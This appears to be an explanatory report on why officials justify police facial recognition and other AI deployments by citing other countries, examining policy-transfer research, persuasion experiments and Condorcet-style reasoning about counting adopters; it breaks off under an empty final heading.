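# When Policymakers Justify AI Deployments by Pointing to Other Countries

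## What is being claimed when a minister says that other countries already do it?

Governments often defend a new surveillance or artificial intelligence (AI) system by saying that other countries already use one. Police chiefs and ministers make this argument for facial recognition, and officials make it for biometric identity schemes, age estimation, risk scoring and medical AI. Political scientists have studied since the 1960s how policies move between governments, and criminologists have done so since around 2000, so the argument can be tested against existing research. In this report, the origin country is the one whose system or evidence the minister cites, and the adopting country is the one where the minister wants to deploy a system.

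In July 2024 Chris Tang, Hong Kong's Secretary for Security, announced that police cameras in public places would gain facial recognition. He called this a "natural trend" and added that "in a lot of other jurisdictions, they are using it already" (Ma, *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition*, 2024). The city's police commissioner, Joe Chow, repeated the argument on television in February 2026 (RTHK, *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year*, 2026), and the police switched the technology on that November (CNA, *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*, 2026). An Irish minister had used much the same argument in 2022.

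Tang named no country and no result in this statement. A listener could take it to mean that the system can be built, that it works, that it is lawful and acceptable, that Hong Kong will fall behind or attract criminals without it, or that the city's foreign partners need Hong Kong to have it. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

### How police facial recognition works

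The meaning of the claim depends a good deal on what "it" refers to. Facial recognition software converts an image of a face into a numerical template and calculates a similarity score to estimate how alike two faces are. UK police use the software mainly in two ways, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, which in the UK contains images of people wanted by the police or the courts. If a face scores above the match threshold, the system alerts officers near the camera, who decide what to do. Otherwise, the system deletes the image automatically. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer takes a suspect's face from CCTV, a phone or social media after the event and searches for it in a store of images. The software lists the most similar faces, and a human operator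 checks them. The UK's Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024.

The police choose the match threshold, usually a number between 0 and 1. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, which are reported matches between images of two different people, but it also misses more people on the watchlist. Some UK police systems use 0.6 for live facial recognition. At that setting, the Metropolitan Police in London had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and made 962 arrests.

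POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which only makes sense as a share of all the faces scanned (ten errors in roughly 3.3 million). As a share of alerts, the same ten errors come to about 0.5%, some 1,600 times the first rate. Both numbers are right, but an official abroad who quotes only one of them gives a very incomplete picture. Neither number measures how many wanted people the cameras missed. The London figures are also for live use, so they don't settle how a different algorithm performs in retrospective searches. Tests in 2025 on an algorithm that UK police commonly use for those searches found more false positives for Black and Asian faces.

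Hong Kong's system does both jobs. The police can search chosen clips for a suspect or ask for an alert when, say, a missing elderly person appears on camera, according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local press reports. So "they are using it" may refer to either. Practice also varies within the UK. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, while forces in Scotland and Northern Ireland used only the retrospective kind.

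### What each of the five claims requires

To show that a system can be built, a minister needs one working example of the same kind and comparable size. This is the easiest claim to support, but a minister can still get it wrong. Tang pointed to some 7.3 million surveillance cameras in the UK and to Singapore's plan for 200,000 by 2030. Those figures are for cameras in general, not cameras with facial recognition. The UK's first permanent facial recognition cameras went up in October 2025, fifteen months after Tang spoke. Hong Kong wants 60,000 cameras in its network, and its police say that limited computing resources will stop them from running facial recognition on every one.

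Claiming that a technology works in other countries requires more evidence than claiming that they use it. Raymond Siu, then Hong Kong's police commissioner, said that surveillance cameras had been "proven to be highly effective in maintaining security in other countries", the South China Morning Post reported. For that to be true and useful, someone must have measured an outcome that matters, such as crimes prevented or solved, and compared it with what would have happened without the cameras. The conditions that produced the result must also exist in the adopting country. Arrest totals do not meet this standard. Hong Kong's police credit their network with helping to detect 2,192 cases by the end of October 2026, but that figure does not show how many of those cases officers would have solved anyway.

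Siu also called cameras a "very common measure" overseas and said that people in Singapore had welcomed them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police chief Raymond Siu backs government plan*. This argument that the system is lawful and acceptable holds only if the origin country's law permits the practice, the adopting country's law contains an equivalent permission, and the two publics have similar views. The UK is an awkward legal precedent. It had no statute specific to police facial recognition when POST wrote, and the government did not announce new laws and an independent watchdog until 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Scotland's government wants to settle whether police use is lawful before any deployment starts, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition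 approach*.

Foreign examples can also count against a deployment. According to a Hong Kong government record, a legislator there reminded the government in June 2019 that some overseas cities had just banned official use of facial recognition. A minister who argues from common practice should also address the places that refused.

The claim about falling behind assumes a rivalry in which criminals or investors choose where to go partly based on police technology, and enough of them would move to matter. Tang told lawmakers in October 2025 that tracking suspects with AI was "something we must do", NDTV reported. Adoption elsewhere does not establish that necessity, because it does not show what happens to a city that goes without the technology.

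A claim that foreign partners require an AI system should be the simplest to check, because a real obligation is written down, for example in a treaty, a data-sharing agreement or the conditions of a loan. For the claim to hold, the text must require that particular system. If it requires only a result, such as reliable identity checks at a border, the adopting country may have other ways to achieve it.

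### Policy transfer, lesson-drawing and diffusion

Researchers use three overlapping terms for the movement of policies between countries. One is policy transfer, which Dolowitz and Marsh's *Learning from abroad* (2000) defines as the use of knowledge about policies, institutions and ideas from one political setting, past or present, to develop policies in another. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers governments that freely adopt a policy from elsewhere and governments that adopt one because a lender insists, and it implies nothing about whether the decision was wise.

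Lesson-drawing is a narrower idea. In *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, Rose (1991) asked when, and how far, a programme that works in one place could work in another. In Rose's account, officials who are dissatisfied with what they have scan programmes elsewhere and finish with a prospective evaluation, a forecast of what would happen if they brought a programme home. Tang's remark corresponds only to the scan. Chow went a little further in his interview, naming technical issues, public acceptance and the legal framework as factors in the decision. A forecast would have to cover that sort of thing.

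Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy across many governments, where one government's choice affects the next. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separated four mechanisms and tested them on antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000:

- Learning: officials judge whether a policy succeeded elsewhere, and adopt it if it did.
- Competition: officials react to economic spillovers, such as the risk that a smoking ban sends diners to the next town.
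- Imitation: officials copy another government in order to look like it.
- Coercion: a more powerful government or institution forces the choice or attaches money to it. US states lowered speed limits and raised drinking ages under threat of losing highway funds.

Learning and imitation can look the same to an observer. Shipan and Volden distinguish them by whether the official focuses on the action (learning) or on the actor who took it (imitation). A child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it has learned, while a child who follows an older brother off the garage roof has imitated him.

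All four mechanisms affected the spread of the smoking laws, though imitation faded sooner than the others, and larger cities learned more and imitated less. Shipan and Volden could not measure each law's success city by city, so they used wide adoption within a state as a proxy for the opportunity to learn, and adoption by the nearest bigger city as a proxy for the prompt to imitate. They defend this by arguing that health research had shown antismoking laws to work and that cities rarely repealed them. They concede that it is harder to say what anyone learned when evidence of success is thin. Police facial recognition is closer to that situation.

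The mechanisms fit the claims fairly well. "It works" is an appeal to learning, "we will fall behind" to competition, and "our partners need it" to pressure that may become coercion. A "natural trend" sounds most like imitation, although an official could use the phrase after careful study.

Similar policies in many countries do not prove that any country borrowed from another. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national AI strategies and found that 71 supported research and 68 called for ethical use, while the strategies diverged on human rights goals. Governments that faced the same technology in the same years could have written similar documents independently, and Faveri and Bhasin warn that analysts who ignore timing may mistake coincidence for influence.

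### Degrees of borrowing and three ways to fail

Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees of transfer. A government can copy an entire programme, emulate it by adopting the ideas but not the details, combine elements from several places, or take inspiration from a foreign example that prompts a change but contributes little to the final policy. The further a government moves from copying, the less it can rely on the origin country's results. A city that takes inspiration from London's camera vans and then builds a fixed network cannot use London's arrest figures to predict its own.

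They also describe three ways in which transfer leads to failure. Uninformed transfer happens when the adopting country knows too little about how the policy operates in the origin country. Anyone who took the UK's 7.3 million cameras as a precedent for facial recognition would be making this mistake. Officials can still lack information after asking their foreign colleagues directly. *Annexe 4 International Briefcam* (2025), on the website of the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, contains an official French survey of the video-analysis software that foreign police use. Austria and Belgium had not yet replied, and details from a German state were still outstanding.

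In incomplete transfer, a country adopts a policy without elements that made it succeed, or made it tolerable, in its country of origin. French police began using Briefcam, an Israeli video-analysis product with a facial recognition function, in 2015. They had no legal framework for it and no authorisation from the data protection authority, according to a deputy's question in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house. An official inspection later confirmed that the use had stayed outside the law until 2023.

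Inappropriate transfer ignores differences in economic, social or political setting. Hong Kong's appeal to the UK runs this risk. British forces must tell the public when they use live facial recognition, except in urgent cases, and they search for people wanted by the police or courts. In *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Hong Kong's police say that their network also serves national security and that they may keep personal data for up to six months. The force adds that officers review whatever the system flags, and local reports say that an officer of at least inspector rank must approve each use. Those are real controls, but they do not make British experience a guide to using cameras for national security, a purpose that British police do not give for theirs.

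### What research on borrowing in policing has found

Jones and Newburn's *Understanding transnational policy flows in security and justice* (2019) is the fullest survey of such borrowing in crime and policing. It describes the same four mechanisms, though it calls imitation "mimicry", and gives examples of each. Anti-money-laundering rules, for instance, spread in large part because developing countries competed to reassure foreign investors. Some governments passed UN-promoted laws against human trafficking and then did not enforce them. Mimicry of this kind resembles what the political scientist Colin Bennett described as using foreign evidence to legitimate a conclusion already reached.

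Jones and Newburn's central finding is that countries adopt each other's rhetoric more easily than each other's programmes. British politicians readily picked up "zero tolerance" and "three strikes" from the United States, and police and officials put real effort into learning from New York, yet the concrete reforms behind the slogans were hardly visible in Britain. Different laws, politics and institutions allowed opponents to resist the ideas and officials to rework them. Jones and Newburn conclude that faithful and successful replication is rare. They also cite the criminologist Michael Tonry's observation that purely technological innovations with few obvious ideological implications spread quickly, while politically charged policies do not. Facial recognition doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a police force can buy it like any other equipment and the dispute over whether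 it should have done so begins afterwards.

Much of this literature is pessimistic, and Jones and Newburn give three reasons. Criminologists took up the subject when harsh American penal policies seemed to be spreading, so they mostly studied policies they disliked. Transfers from rich countries to poor ones recalled colonial rule. And borrowed policies, even well-meant ones such as community policing, often ran into problems when they were introduced. Only the last reason is evidence about whether borrowing works. The first reflects researchers' interests, and the colonial objection would stand even if a borrowed policy did everything its sponsors promised.

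Nobody has a reliable success rate for policy transfer either. Jones and Newburn say that rigorous evidence on the scale of transfer is not available, and that studies of famous cases miss failed attempts and policies that officials devised without looking abroad. They also cite transfers that offset the gloomy record, including the abolition of the death penalty, protections against torture in custody and public-health approaches to violence. International institutions pressed governments hard on the first two, so outside pressure does not always produce bad policy. Jones and Newburn recommend something close to Rose's forecast, in which officials consider how a policy would work in its new setting before transferring it, but they add the moral question of whether the policy is worth having. They note that much borrowing goes ahead without any such analysis.

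## Why do officials cite foreign examples, and do the examples persuade?

Chris Tang pointed to other places when he defended Hong Kong's cameras, though he could have relied on the city's own crime figures. Officials who mention a foreign system usually do so to serve a purpose in a domestic argument. *How States Utilize Foreign Evidence*, by the political scientist Colin Bennett (1991), asks how people in one country use evidence about a programme in another, and how that use may explain why their own government adopts it. In his account, elites and activists use such evidence for five purposes: to get an issue onto the agenda, ease political pressure, provide a model to follow, show which options exist, and support a conclusion they have already reached.

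### Bennett's five uses, with examples

An issue reaches the agenda when the public starts to think it deserves attention, or when a legislature or ministry starts to work on it. Campaigners use foreign examples for both purposes. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, requires platforms to check ages, and some do so by estimating age from a face. Politicians and campaigners in other countries have cited the ban when calling for age checks at home. The Hong Kong legislator who raised foreign bans on facial recognition in 2019 also used foreign examples, in that case to argue for restraint.

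Officials can cite foreign examples to mollify pressure, that is, to calm critics. Raymond Siu's remark that people in Singapore had welcomed cameras could calm worried residents by suggesting that they will get used to cameras too. A promise to study foreign experience can also calm critics, and it commits the government to very little.

A foreign example gives officials a working model to point to when people ask what a proposal would look like. In October 2025, shortly after his government announced a digital identity scheme, UK prime minister Keir Starmer visited Mumbai and praised Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Aadhaar relies on fingerprints and iris scans, which the British plan did not include. Aadhaar could therefore show that a very large identity scheme is possible, but it offered little evidence of how the British one would work.

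The French survey of the video-analysis software that foreign police use is an example of citing other countries to show the range of options. Of these cases, it is also the closest to Rose's idea of scanning programmes elsewhere before making a forecast.

In this report, legitimating use means citing foreign examples to reinforce a conclusion already reached. When Joe Chow told television viewers in February 2026 that other places used facial recognition too, Hong Kong's government had been publicly committed to the technology for nineteen months.

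One remark can serve several of these purposes, so the list does not separate honest officials from dishonest ones. More importantly, Bennett argues that the importer's interests dictate the nature, timing and origins of the evidence that enters debate. In Hong Kong, officials cited the number of cameras in other places but not error rates (nature). They did so while announcing or defending a plan (timing), and they chose the UK and Singapore over the cities that had banned the technology (origins). Even if each statement is true, the public may get a skewed picture, because someone with a stake in the outcome chose the statements. Opponents also choose their examples selectively, and they have most reason to cite foreign failures when adoption looks likely.

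Foreign evidence may also matter less than the debate suggests. Bennett (1997), in *Understanding ripple effects*, compared explanations for the spread of ombudsmen, freedom of information laws and data protection laws. Two of those explanations are that the reforms resulted from modernisation, through either the growth of the state or democratisation. If either is right, a government that cited a neighbour's law could have passed its own without that example.

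### Foreign models as outside authority

Jürgen Schriewer, a German scholar of comparative education, called the use of foreign examples in domestic disputes externalisation. Reformers normally justify changes to a school system by appealing to its own traditions and values. When people at home no longer agree on those, reformers appeal to something outside the dispute, such as another country's schools or an international ranking.

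Gita Steiner-Khamsi, who studies policy borrowing in education, added that governments tend to cite foreign examples during long domestic conflicts, often for reforms that local politicians had already proposed. Because a foreign example is not associated with any domestic party, rivals can support the reform without conceding to each other. After Germany scored poorly in the first round of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, Germans on opposing sides of the school debate found support for their views in Finland, which had scored well.

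Police facial recognition suits this kind of appeal because a police chief and a privacy group distrust each other's figures. A foreign force seems to have no side in their argument, although it does have an interest in looking successful. The mimicry that Jones and Newburn describe in security policy has a related motive. Governments copy perceived international leaders to look advanced and responsible to audiences at home and abroad. If these accounts are right, officials should cite other countries more often when the domestic dispute intensifies, and the countries they cite should change more with local politics than with new results. Researchers could check both predictions against parliamentary records. However, the education research consists largely of case studies of schools, and policing may differ.

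### Why some countries come to mind

Officials choose their examples from only some of the world's programmes. In *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform* (2007), the political scientist Kurt Weyland studied how Latin American governments came to copy Chile, which had replaced a state pension funded by current workers with private accounts. He counted nine countries that had introduced private pensions inspired by Chile's. From fieldwork in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru, he argued that many of the decisions depended on three mental shortcuts that psychologists had documented.

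Availability is the tendency to give vivid information too much weight. Helga Salinas, then budget director at Bolivia's finance ministry, was looking for a way to stem the pension system's losses when she heard José Piñera, the father of Chile's privatisation, speak at a business conference. She came away thinking full privatisation was the answer. In El Salvador, the government hired a Chilean consultant to advise on moderate changes to the existing system, and he introduced officials to privatisation instead. A rival design from Europe got little attention in the region.

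Representativeness leads people to draw large conclusions from small samples, short trends and superficial resemblance. Chile's private funds earned very high returns at first and the country's economy boomed, so officials elsewhere inferred that the private model was inherently better and had caused the growth. Anchoring keeps people close to their starting point. Several governments began with bills copied from Chile, and later political bargaining mostly changed the administration or coverage of the new systems but left the private funds at their core.

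Weyland also found that Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru copied Chile most closely, although they had far smaller formal labour markets and less developed capital markets. These governments had few pension specialists, and rapid turnover left officials little time to consider alternatives, so they relied on Chilean advisers. Costa Rica and Brazil had more expertise, considered more evidence and adapted Chile's model more.

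Police could easily take the same shortcuts. London's police publish arrest totals in English, which makes them easier to find and remember than a trial that another force quietly abandoned. A city that installs cameras during a general fall in crime may credit the cameras. And a force is anchoring if it sets its match threshold at 0.6 because some UK systems do, without testing that setting on its own cameras and population.

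Looking to a nearby or successful country can be reasonable, however. The political scientist Covadonga Meseguer modelled governments as rational learners and found that they too would seem especially sensitive to neighbours and good performers. A neighbour's experience may be more relevant. Cruz and Pereira (2025), in *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*, treat the reason for the pattern as unsettled. Weyland's case is stronger than the pattern alone because his interviews show how officials decided and the closest copying happened where the fit was worst, but it rests on only five countries.

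Weyland's officials also differ from those Steiner-Khamsi describes. Salinas had a problem and no solution, and the foreign example changed her mind. An official can therefore sincerely rely on a badly chosen example, so inferring a motive from the quality of the evidence requires care.

### Do foreign examples change what voters think?

Politicians may also cite other countries because voters respond to it. In survey experiments on family policy, *Diffusion through Democracy* (Linos 2011) found that even US voters, who might be expected to care little about foreign practice, shifted their positions substantially when they learned what the United Nations recommended and what other countries had chosen. It also found that OECD governments were disproportionately likely to mimic the family policies of countries whose news their citizens followed. Voters mostly hear about large and nearby countries,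 so those are the examples that help a politician.

Linos developed the argument in a 2013 book. According to Brown's (2013) summary in *Book Review*, voters are reassured when their government follows a familiar country, even if the proposal is untested. Politicians anticipate this, and because a complicated new idea is hard to explain, they prefer to present a single well-known model. One consequence, according to *Katerina Linos*, a profile by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, is that countries often adopt the same law even where it fits poorly. Brown thinks the theory should be limited to rich industrialised countries, since its cases come from them.

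*Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, a later and broader review by Linos and Adam Chilton, reports that in multiple US studies, arguments from international law and norms moved opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points. But such arguments combine the claim that a practice breaks a rule with the claim that other countries do things differently. Only the second resembles a minister's argument that other countries are already using an AI system.

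*Public Preferences for International Law Compliance* (Kuzushima, McElwain and Shiraito, 2020) tested appeals to international law separately from appeals to what other countries do. The experiment surveyed 2,954 people in Japan in August 2020 about four Japanese practices that have drawn foreign criticism: the rule that married couples share a surname, commercial whaling, the lack of penalties for hate speech, and the death penalty. One randomly chosen group read that the practice was said to violate international law. Another read this and also that Japan's constitution requires the country to observe treaties. A third read only that "more than 80% of the developed countries" did not have such a system. A control group got none of this information.

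The statement about other countries had no statistically significant effect on any of the four issues. The constitutional message raised support for reform by 0.16 points on a six-point scale for surnames and 0.20 for whaling, although only the whaling result survived a correction for testing many effects at once. The estimates for the message about other countries were all positive or close to zero, so a small effect remains possible. The wording also named no country and described no results. (Whether a count of adopters ought to persuade anyone is a separate question from whether it does.)

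More detailed examples were more persuasive in the United States. Mackin, Spelman and Waytz (2024) ran four experiments with 2,524 Americans for *Learning about successfully implemented sustainability policies abroad increases support*. In one, people who read how Paris had redesigned its streets for cyclists and pedestrians rated similar American policies at 5.48 out of 7, against 4.74 for people who read about car-centred planning in the United States. An article about Danish wind power had a smaller effect (5.73 against 5.32). Reading about Bogotá raised ratings about as much as reading about Paris (5.42 and 5.43, against 4.99 in the control group), which is a little surprising if voters respond mainly to familiar countries.

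These samples were not nationally representative, and the policies were already fairly popular. The effect on behaviour was also less consistent than the effect on opinion. Readers of the Danish article gave slightly more of a one-dollar bonus to a wind-energy organisation (about 81 cents against 75), but the cycling articles made no significant difference to how people divided a similar bonus. Because participants had read that the policies succeeded, the results are better evidence that "it worked there" persuades people than that "they have it there" does. The Japanese and American studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison to settle the point.

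The same foreign example can shift public opinion in opposite directions in two countries. Chiang, Kuo and colleagues, in *What Do Voters Learn from Foreign News?*, showed people in Taiwan and Japan news about South Korea's trade agreement with China. Opposition to a similar agreement fell by 6 percentage points in Taiwan and rose by around 8 in Japan. They favour the explanation that people follow countries they regard as peers and may react against others. Foreign refusals can also persuade. Malet (2022), in *Cross-National Social Influence*, used two surveys that happened to be under way when French voters rejected the European Constitution in 2005, and found that the vote increased opposition to the constitution abroad.

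None of these experiments concerned surveillance. Parental leave and cycle lanes offer most people some benefit, while facial recognition may make one person feel safer and lead to another being wrongly stopped. The experiments also measured opinion in surveys, mostly straight after a single message, whereas in a real debate somebody would mention the cities that banned the technology. Police can often buy a system without a vote, so officials may need to persuade a regulator, a budget committee or a court rather than voters, and the experiments didn't test those audiences.

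### China as the negative reference

Officials also cite countries they do not want to resemble, usually China in arguments about facial recognition. They say, in effect, that a Chinese-style system tracks everyone, while their own looks only for people on a watchlist, deletes other faces and leaves the decision to an officer. Researchers in comparative education call such a country a negative reference society. German newspapers treated Shanghai in much this way, attributing its excellent PISA scores to drilling that Germany should not copy.

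The contrast depends on how the audience feels about the country. *The Geopolitics of Diffusion* reports an experiment that randomly varied whether a foreign country was presented as a friend or a rival. Its preliminary results suggest that this affects support for adopting the country's environmental policies. The appeal to China may therefore work even on people who know little about Chinese policing.

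A system can be milder than China's without being lawful, accurate or needed. The relevant comparisons are with having no system and with the strictest safeguards that a similar country has managed to operate. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, and politicians often presented this ban as a rejection of Chinese practice. But the Act also permits police to use live facial recognition in public for listed purposes and under conditions, and the ban on social scoring does not address objections to that police use.

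A negative example can still be useful if it is specific. An official who says that Chinese authorities have used facial recognition to track an ethnic minority, and then points to the clause in domestic law that forbids this, gives people something to check. More often, officials cite the UK to show that a system is normal and China to show that it is restrained, a combination that can make almost any system look moderate.

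### How to recognise legitimating use

Nobody can observe an official's motive directly, but some signs are visible from outside.

The clearest sign is that the decision came before the evidence. Dates of announcements, tenders and contracts are often public, and a ministry that commissions its review of foreign practice after signing the contract can hardly have based its choice on that review. Hong Kong fits this pattern because the announcement came before the televised comparisons, although officials may have studied foreign systems privately before July 2024. A late review can still be sincere if the government could cancel, so it helps to ask what result would have led it to cancel.

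Another sign is that the official leaves out places that refused the technology. A minister in a short interview can't list every example, but a written justification has room to include refusals. If it names five adopters and no city that banned the technology, its writers either did not look for refusals or chose not to mention them. The omission matters most when someone has already told the government about the refusals, as the legislator in Hong Kong did in 2019.

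The third sign is that the example is never updated. The British government has since decided to change the rules for police facial recognition, so anyone who still cites British practice from 2024 as a model is citing arrangements that Britain plans to replace. The Chilean pension example also went out of date. In 2008, Chile added a public solidarity pension, and Argentina, one of the nine countries on Weyland's list, nationalised its private accounts. An official who was learning from Chile would have wanted to know about both changes.

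Carelessness can produce any of these signs, and Weyland's officials would have shown some of them while sincerely believing in the model. But when the signs appear together, especially after critics have pointed out the gaps, it is much more likely that officials are using the example to legitimate a policy.

Defenders of a deployment can fairly reply that none of this shows the argument to be wrong, because its soundness doesn't depend on who makes it or why. If a foreign trial measured a real fall in crime, the trial is no weaker because a minister found it after making up his mind. Governments also have to justify their decisions in public, and a foreign example may help them explain a decision based on good domestic evidence. Critics who cite San Francisco's ban are no less selective, and they may still be right.

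The reply works for evidence that people can inspect. It is weaker when the public has only the official's word, as with "a lot of other jurisdictions", because listeners must then trust that the official looked widely and summarised fairly. A motive to do otherwise is a good reason to doubt both. When an official seems to be citing foreign examples to legitimate a decision, it is sensible to ask for the underlying study, the date and the list of refusals. If the official can supply them, the motive no longer matters much.

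## Does it count as evidence that many countries have adopted a system?

An official may be able to supply a long list of countries that have adopted a system, with dates. A tally of this kind had no clear effect on opinion in the Japanese survey experiment, but the respondents may have been wrong to ignore it. If many governments have studied the same question and most have reached the same answer, a government deciding later could reasonably learn something from the tally, even without reading their studies.

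### The argument for counting countries

The American law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein carefully defended this idea in *The Law of Other States* (2006). They asked whether judges should consider laws elsewhere, but their reasoning applies equally to ministers. It uses a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

In the theorem, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is greater than 50%. The members are also independent, so one being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If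 each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 15 members is right about 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

According to *Condorcet and the Constitution*, Rosenkranz's reply to Posner and Sunstein, they infer from this that courts may be wise to rely on the majority view of foreign governments. Chris Tang makes the same argument about ministers, but without giving the reasoning.

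Posner and Sunstein attach three conditions to the theorem. First, each government must act on what it has learned for itself. A country that installs cameras because a lender insists on them has expressed no view about cameras. Second, the countries must be similar in the ways that matter, since a system that suits a state with strong courts may be a mistake in one without them. Third, governments must decide independently rather than copy each other. Posner and Sunstein think the theorem gives qualified support to American state courts that consult other states' laws, but they are more doubtful about the US Supreme Court's use of foreign law.

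### What copying does to the numbers

An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose fifteen countries consider the same system, and adopting it is initially equally likely to be right for all of them or wrong for all of them. Each country judges correctly with probability 0.6, whichever is true. Ten adopt the system and five decline.

If each country has a 0.6 chance of adopting the system when adopting is right and a 0.4 chance when it is wrong, each independent adoption multiplies the odds that adopting is right by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each refusal divides them by 1.5. Ten adoptions and five refusals leave a net five adoptions, which raise even odds to 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88.

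| How the ten adoptions and five refusals arose | Odds that adopting is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 countries judged for themselves | 1.5⁵ = 7.6 to 1 | 0.88 |
| The same, but the official counts only the adopters | 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7 to 1 | 0.98 (too high) |
| Five of the ten adopters copied another | 1.5⁰ = 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Nine of the ten adopters copied the first | 1.5⁻⁴ = 0.2 to 1 | 0.16 |

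A minister who lists the countries that have a system and stops there makes the mistake shown in the second row. In the last row, only one of the ten adoptions reflects a real judgement, and five real judgements went against adoption. The public list of adopters is the same in all four rows, so a listener cannot tell from the list alone whether it is strong evidence for the system or evidence against it.

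The result can reverse even when countries decide independently. The example assumed that countries are as good at rejecting bad systems as at accepting good ones. Suppose instead that they are keen on new technology, and adopt 90% of the good systems they consider and 70% of the bad ones. If good and bad systems are equally common, they are still right 60% of the time overall. But now we would expect 13 or 14 of the 15 countries to adopt a good system and 10 or 11 to adopt a bad one. So if ten adopt a system, it is probably bad, and the probability that adopting it is right drops to about 0.05. An official who cites a list of adopters should be able to say how many of them would have adopted the system even if it were bad.

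Nobody knows how accurately governments judge surveillance systems, so these figures only illustrate the reasoning. If each country were right 55% of the time, the 0.88 in the first row would fall to 0.73. If each were right less than half the time, a majority in favour would be a reason to reject the system.

### Published objections

One objection is that governments' decisions may not be independent even if the governments have had no contact with each other. The Stanford entry calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are independent because the voters do not influence each other. Voters who see the same evidence, use the same concepts or work under the same conditions tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose fifteen police forces separately read the same accuracy test, which used clear, front-facing photographs. Even though none copied another, all of them may overestimate how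 well the software works on a dark street.

Theorists have tried to fix this by requiring only that votes be independent once the shared evidence is accounted for. But then each voter must be more likely right than wrong whatever the shared evidence is, even when it is misleading, which is rarely plausible. The entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It concludes that larger groups may well decide better than smaller ones, but that even a huge group is not infallible.

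A different objection is that the theorem applies only where one option is correct by a standard that does not depend on the vote, and some questions may have no such option. Sunstein has compared consulting foreign law to consulting foreign doctors. Tripkovic (2019), in *The Morality of Foreign Law*, replies that the comparison works only if the truth is what leads the doctors, or the countries, to agree. Many countries have abolished the death penalty, but Tripkovic argues that social, economic and cultural changes explain this better than the discovery of a moral fact does. If the penalty was always wrong, that did not stop people from using it for millennia. He grants that this shows only that agreement is poor evidence of moral truths, not that there are none. The legal scholar Ernest Young had earlier dismissed relying on a foreign consensus as "counting noses", because a court that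 does so defers to numbers instead of reasons.

Tripkovic is writing about moral questions in constitutional cases, so the objection does not cover everything a minister has to decide. Agreement among careful governments could be evidence on a factual question, such as whether cameras help to solve robberies. The objection is much stronger when the question is one of value, such as whether solving more robberies is worth scanning everyone's face. A government decides both questions when it adopts the cameras, so a count of adopters can't show whether governments agreed about the facts or merely had similar priorities.

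Tripkovic does think foreign law can usefully prompt judges to examine their own community's values. A minister could use foreign practice in the same way, but then the reasons other countries gave would matter rather than the number of countries.

### How sensible governments end up copying

Countries adopt systems one after another, and later ones can see what earlier ones did. *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) examines this problem for Sunstein's argument, using courts that influence each other in sequence. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch had already shown in 1992 how such a sequence can go wrong even if everyone in it reasons well. They called the result an informational cascade, a run of decisions in which later deciders follow earlier ones without adding their own judgement.

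In one model, countries decide in turn, and each sees the choices made before it. The first country follows its own judgement. If the second country's judgement agrees with the first country's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the two pieces of information cancel out, and it tosses a coin. Suppose the first two both adopt. The third should adopt even if its own judgement is against it, because the first adoption cancels its doubts and the second is still weak evidence in favour. The fourth learns nothing from the third, which would have adopted whatever it thought, so it faces the same choice and also adopts, as does every country after it.

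If countries decide in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and each country's own judgement is right 60% of the time, they settle into the correct choice about 63% of the time and the wrong one about 37%. A hundred countries deciding this way are barely more reliable than one, while a majority of 101 that decided separately would be right 98% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also pointed out that one new public result can reverse such a cascade, because so little information supports it.

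Deciders in the model see others' choices but not their reasons or results, whereas a real official can ask a foreign ministry about both. A government that publishes an honest evaluation gives later governments better evidence than its example alone. But access to results does not always prevent the problem, since the Latin American officials who copied Chile's pension system had seen its early results and read too much into them.

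### Shared suppliers

Several governments may also listen to the same supplier or consultant. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Feldstein (2019) found that governments in at least 75 of the 176 countries studied were using AI surveillance. China's Huawei supplied the technology to at least 50 countries, and Japan's NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, supplied it to 14.

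Fifty customers of one company could each have assessed its system carefully, but if they all relied on the company's demonstrations, their assessments share any faults in those demonstrations. A government that accepts a free or subsidised system also has not shown that it thinks the system is worth the full cost. Feldstein found that Chinese companies' pitches often came with soft loans (loans on easier terms than a bank would offer), and that countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda might not otherwise have obtained the technology. In 2017 Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a surveillance system to show off its "safe city" model.

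### What a raw count hides

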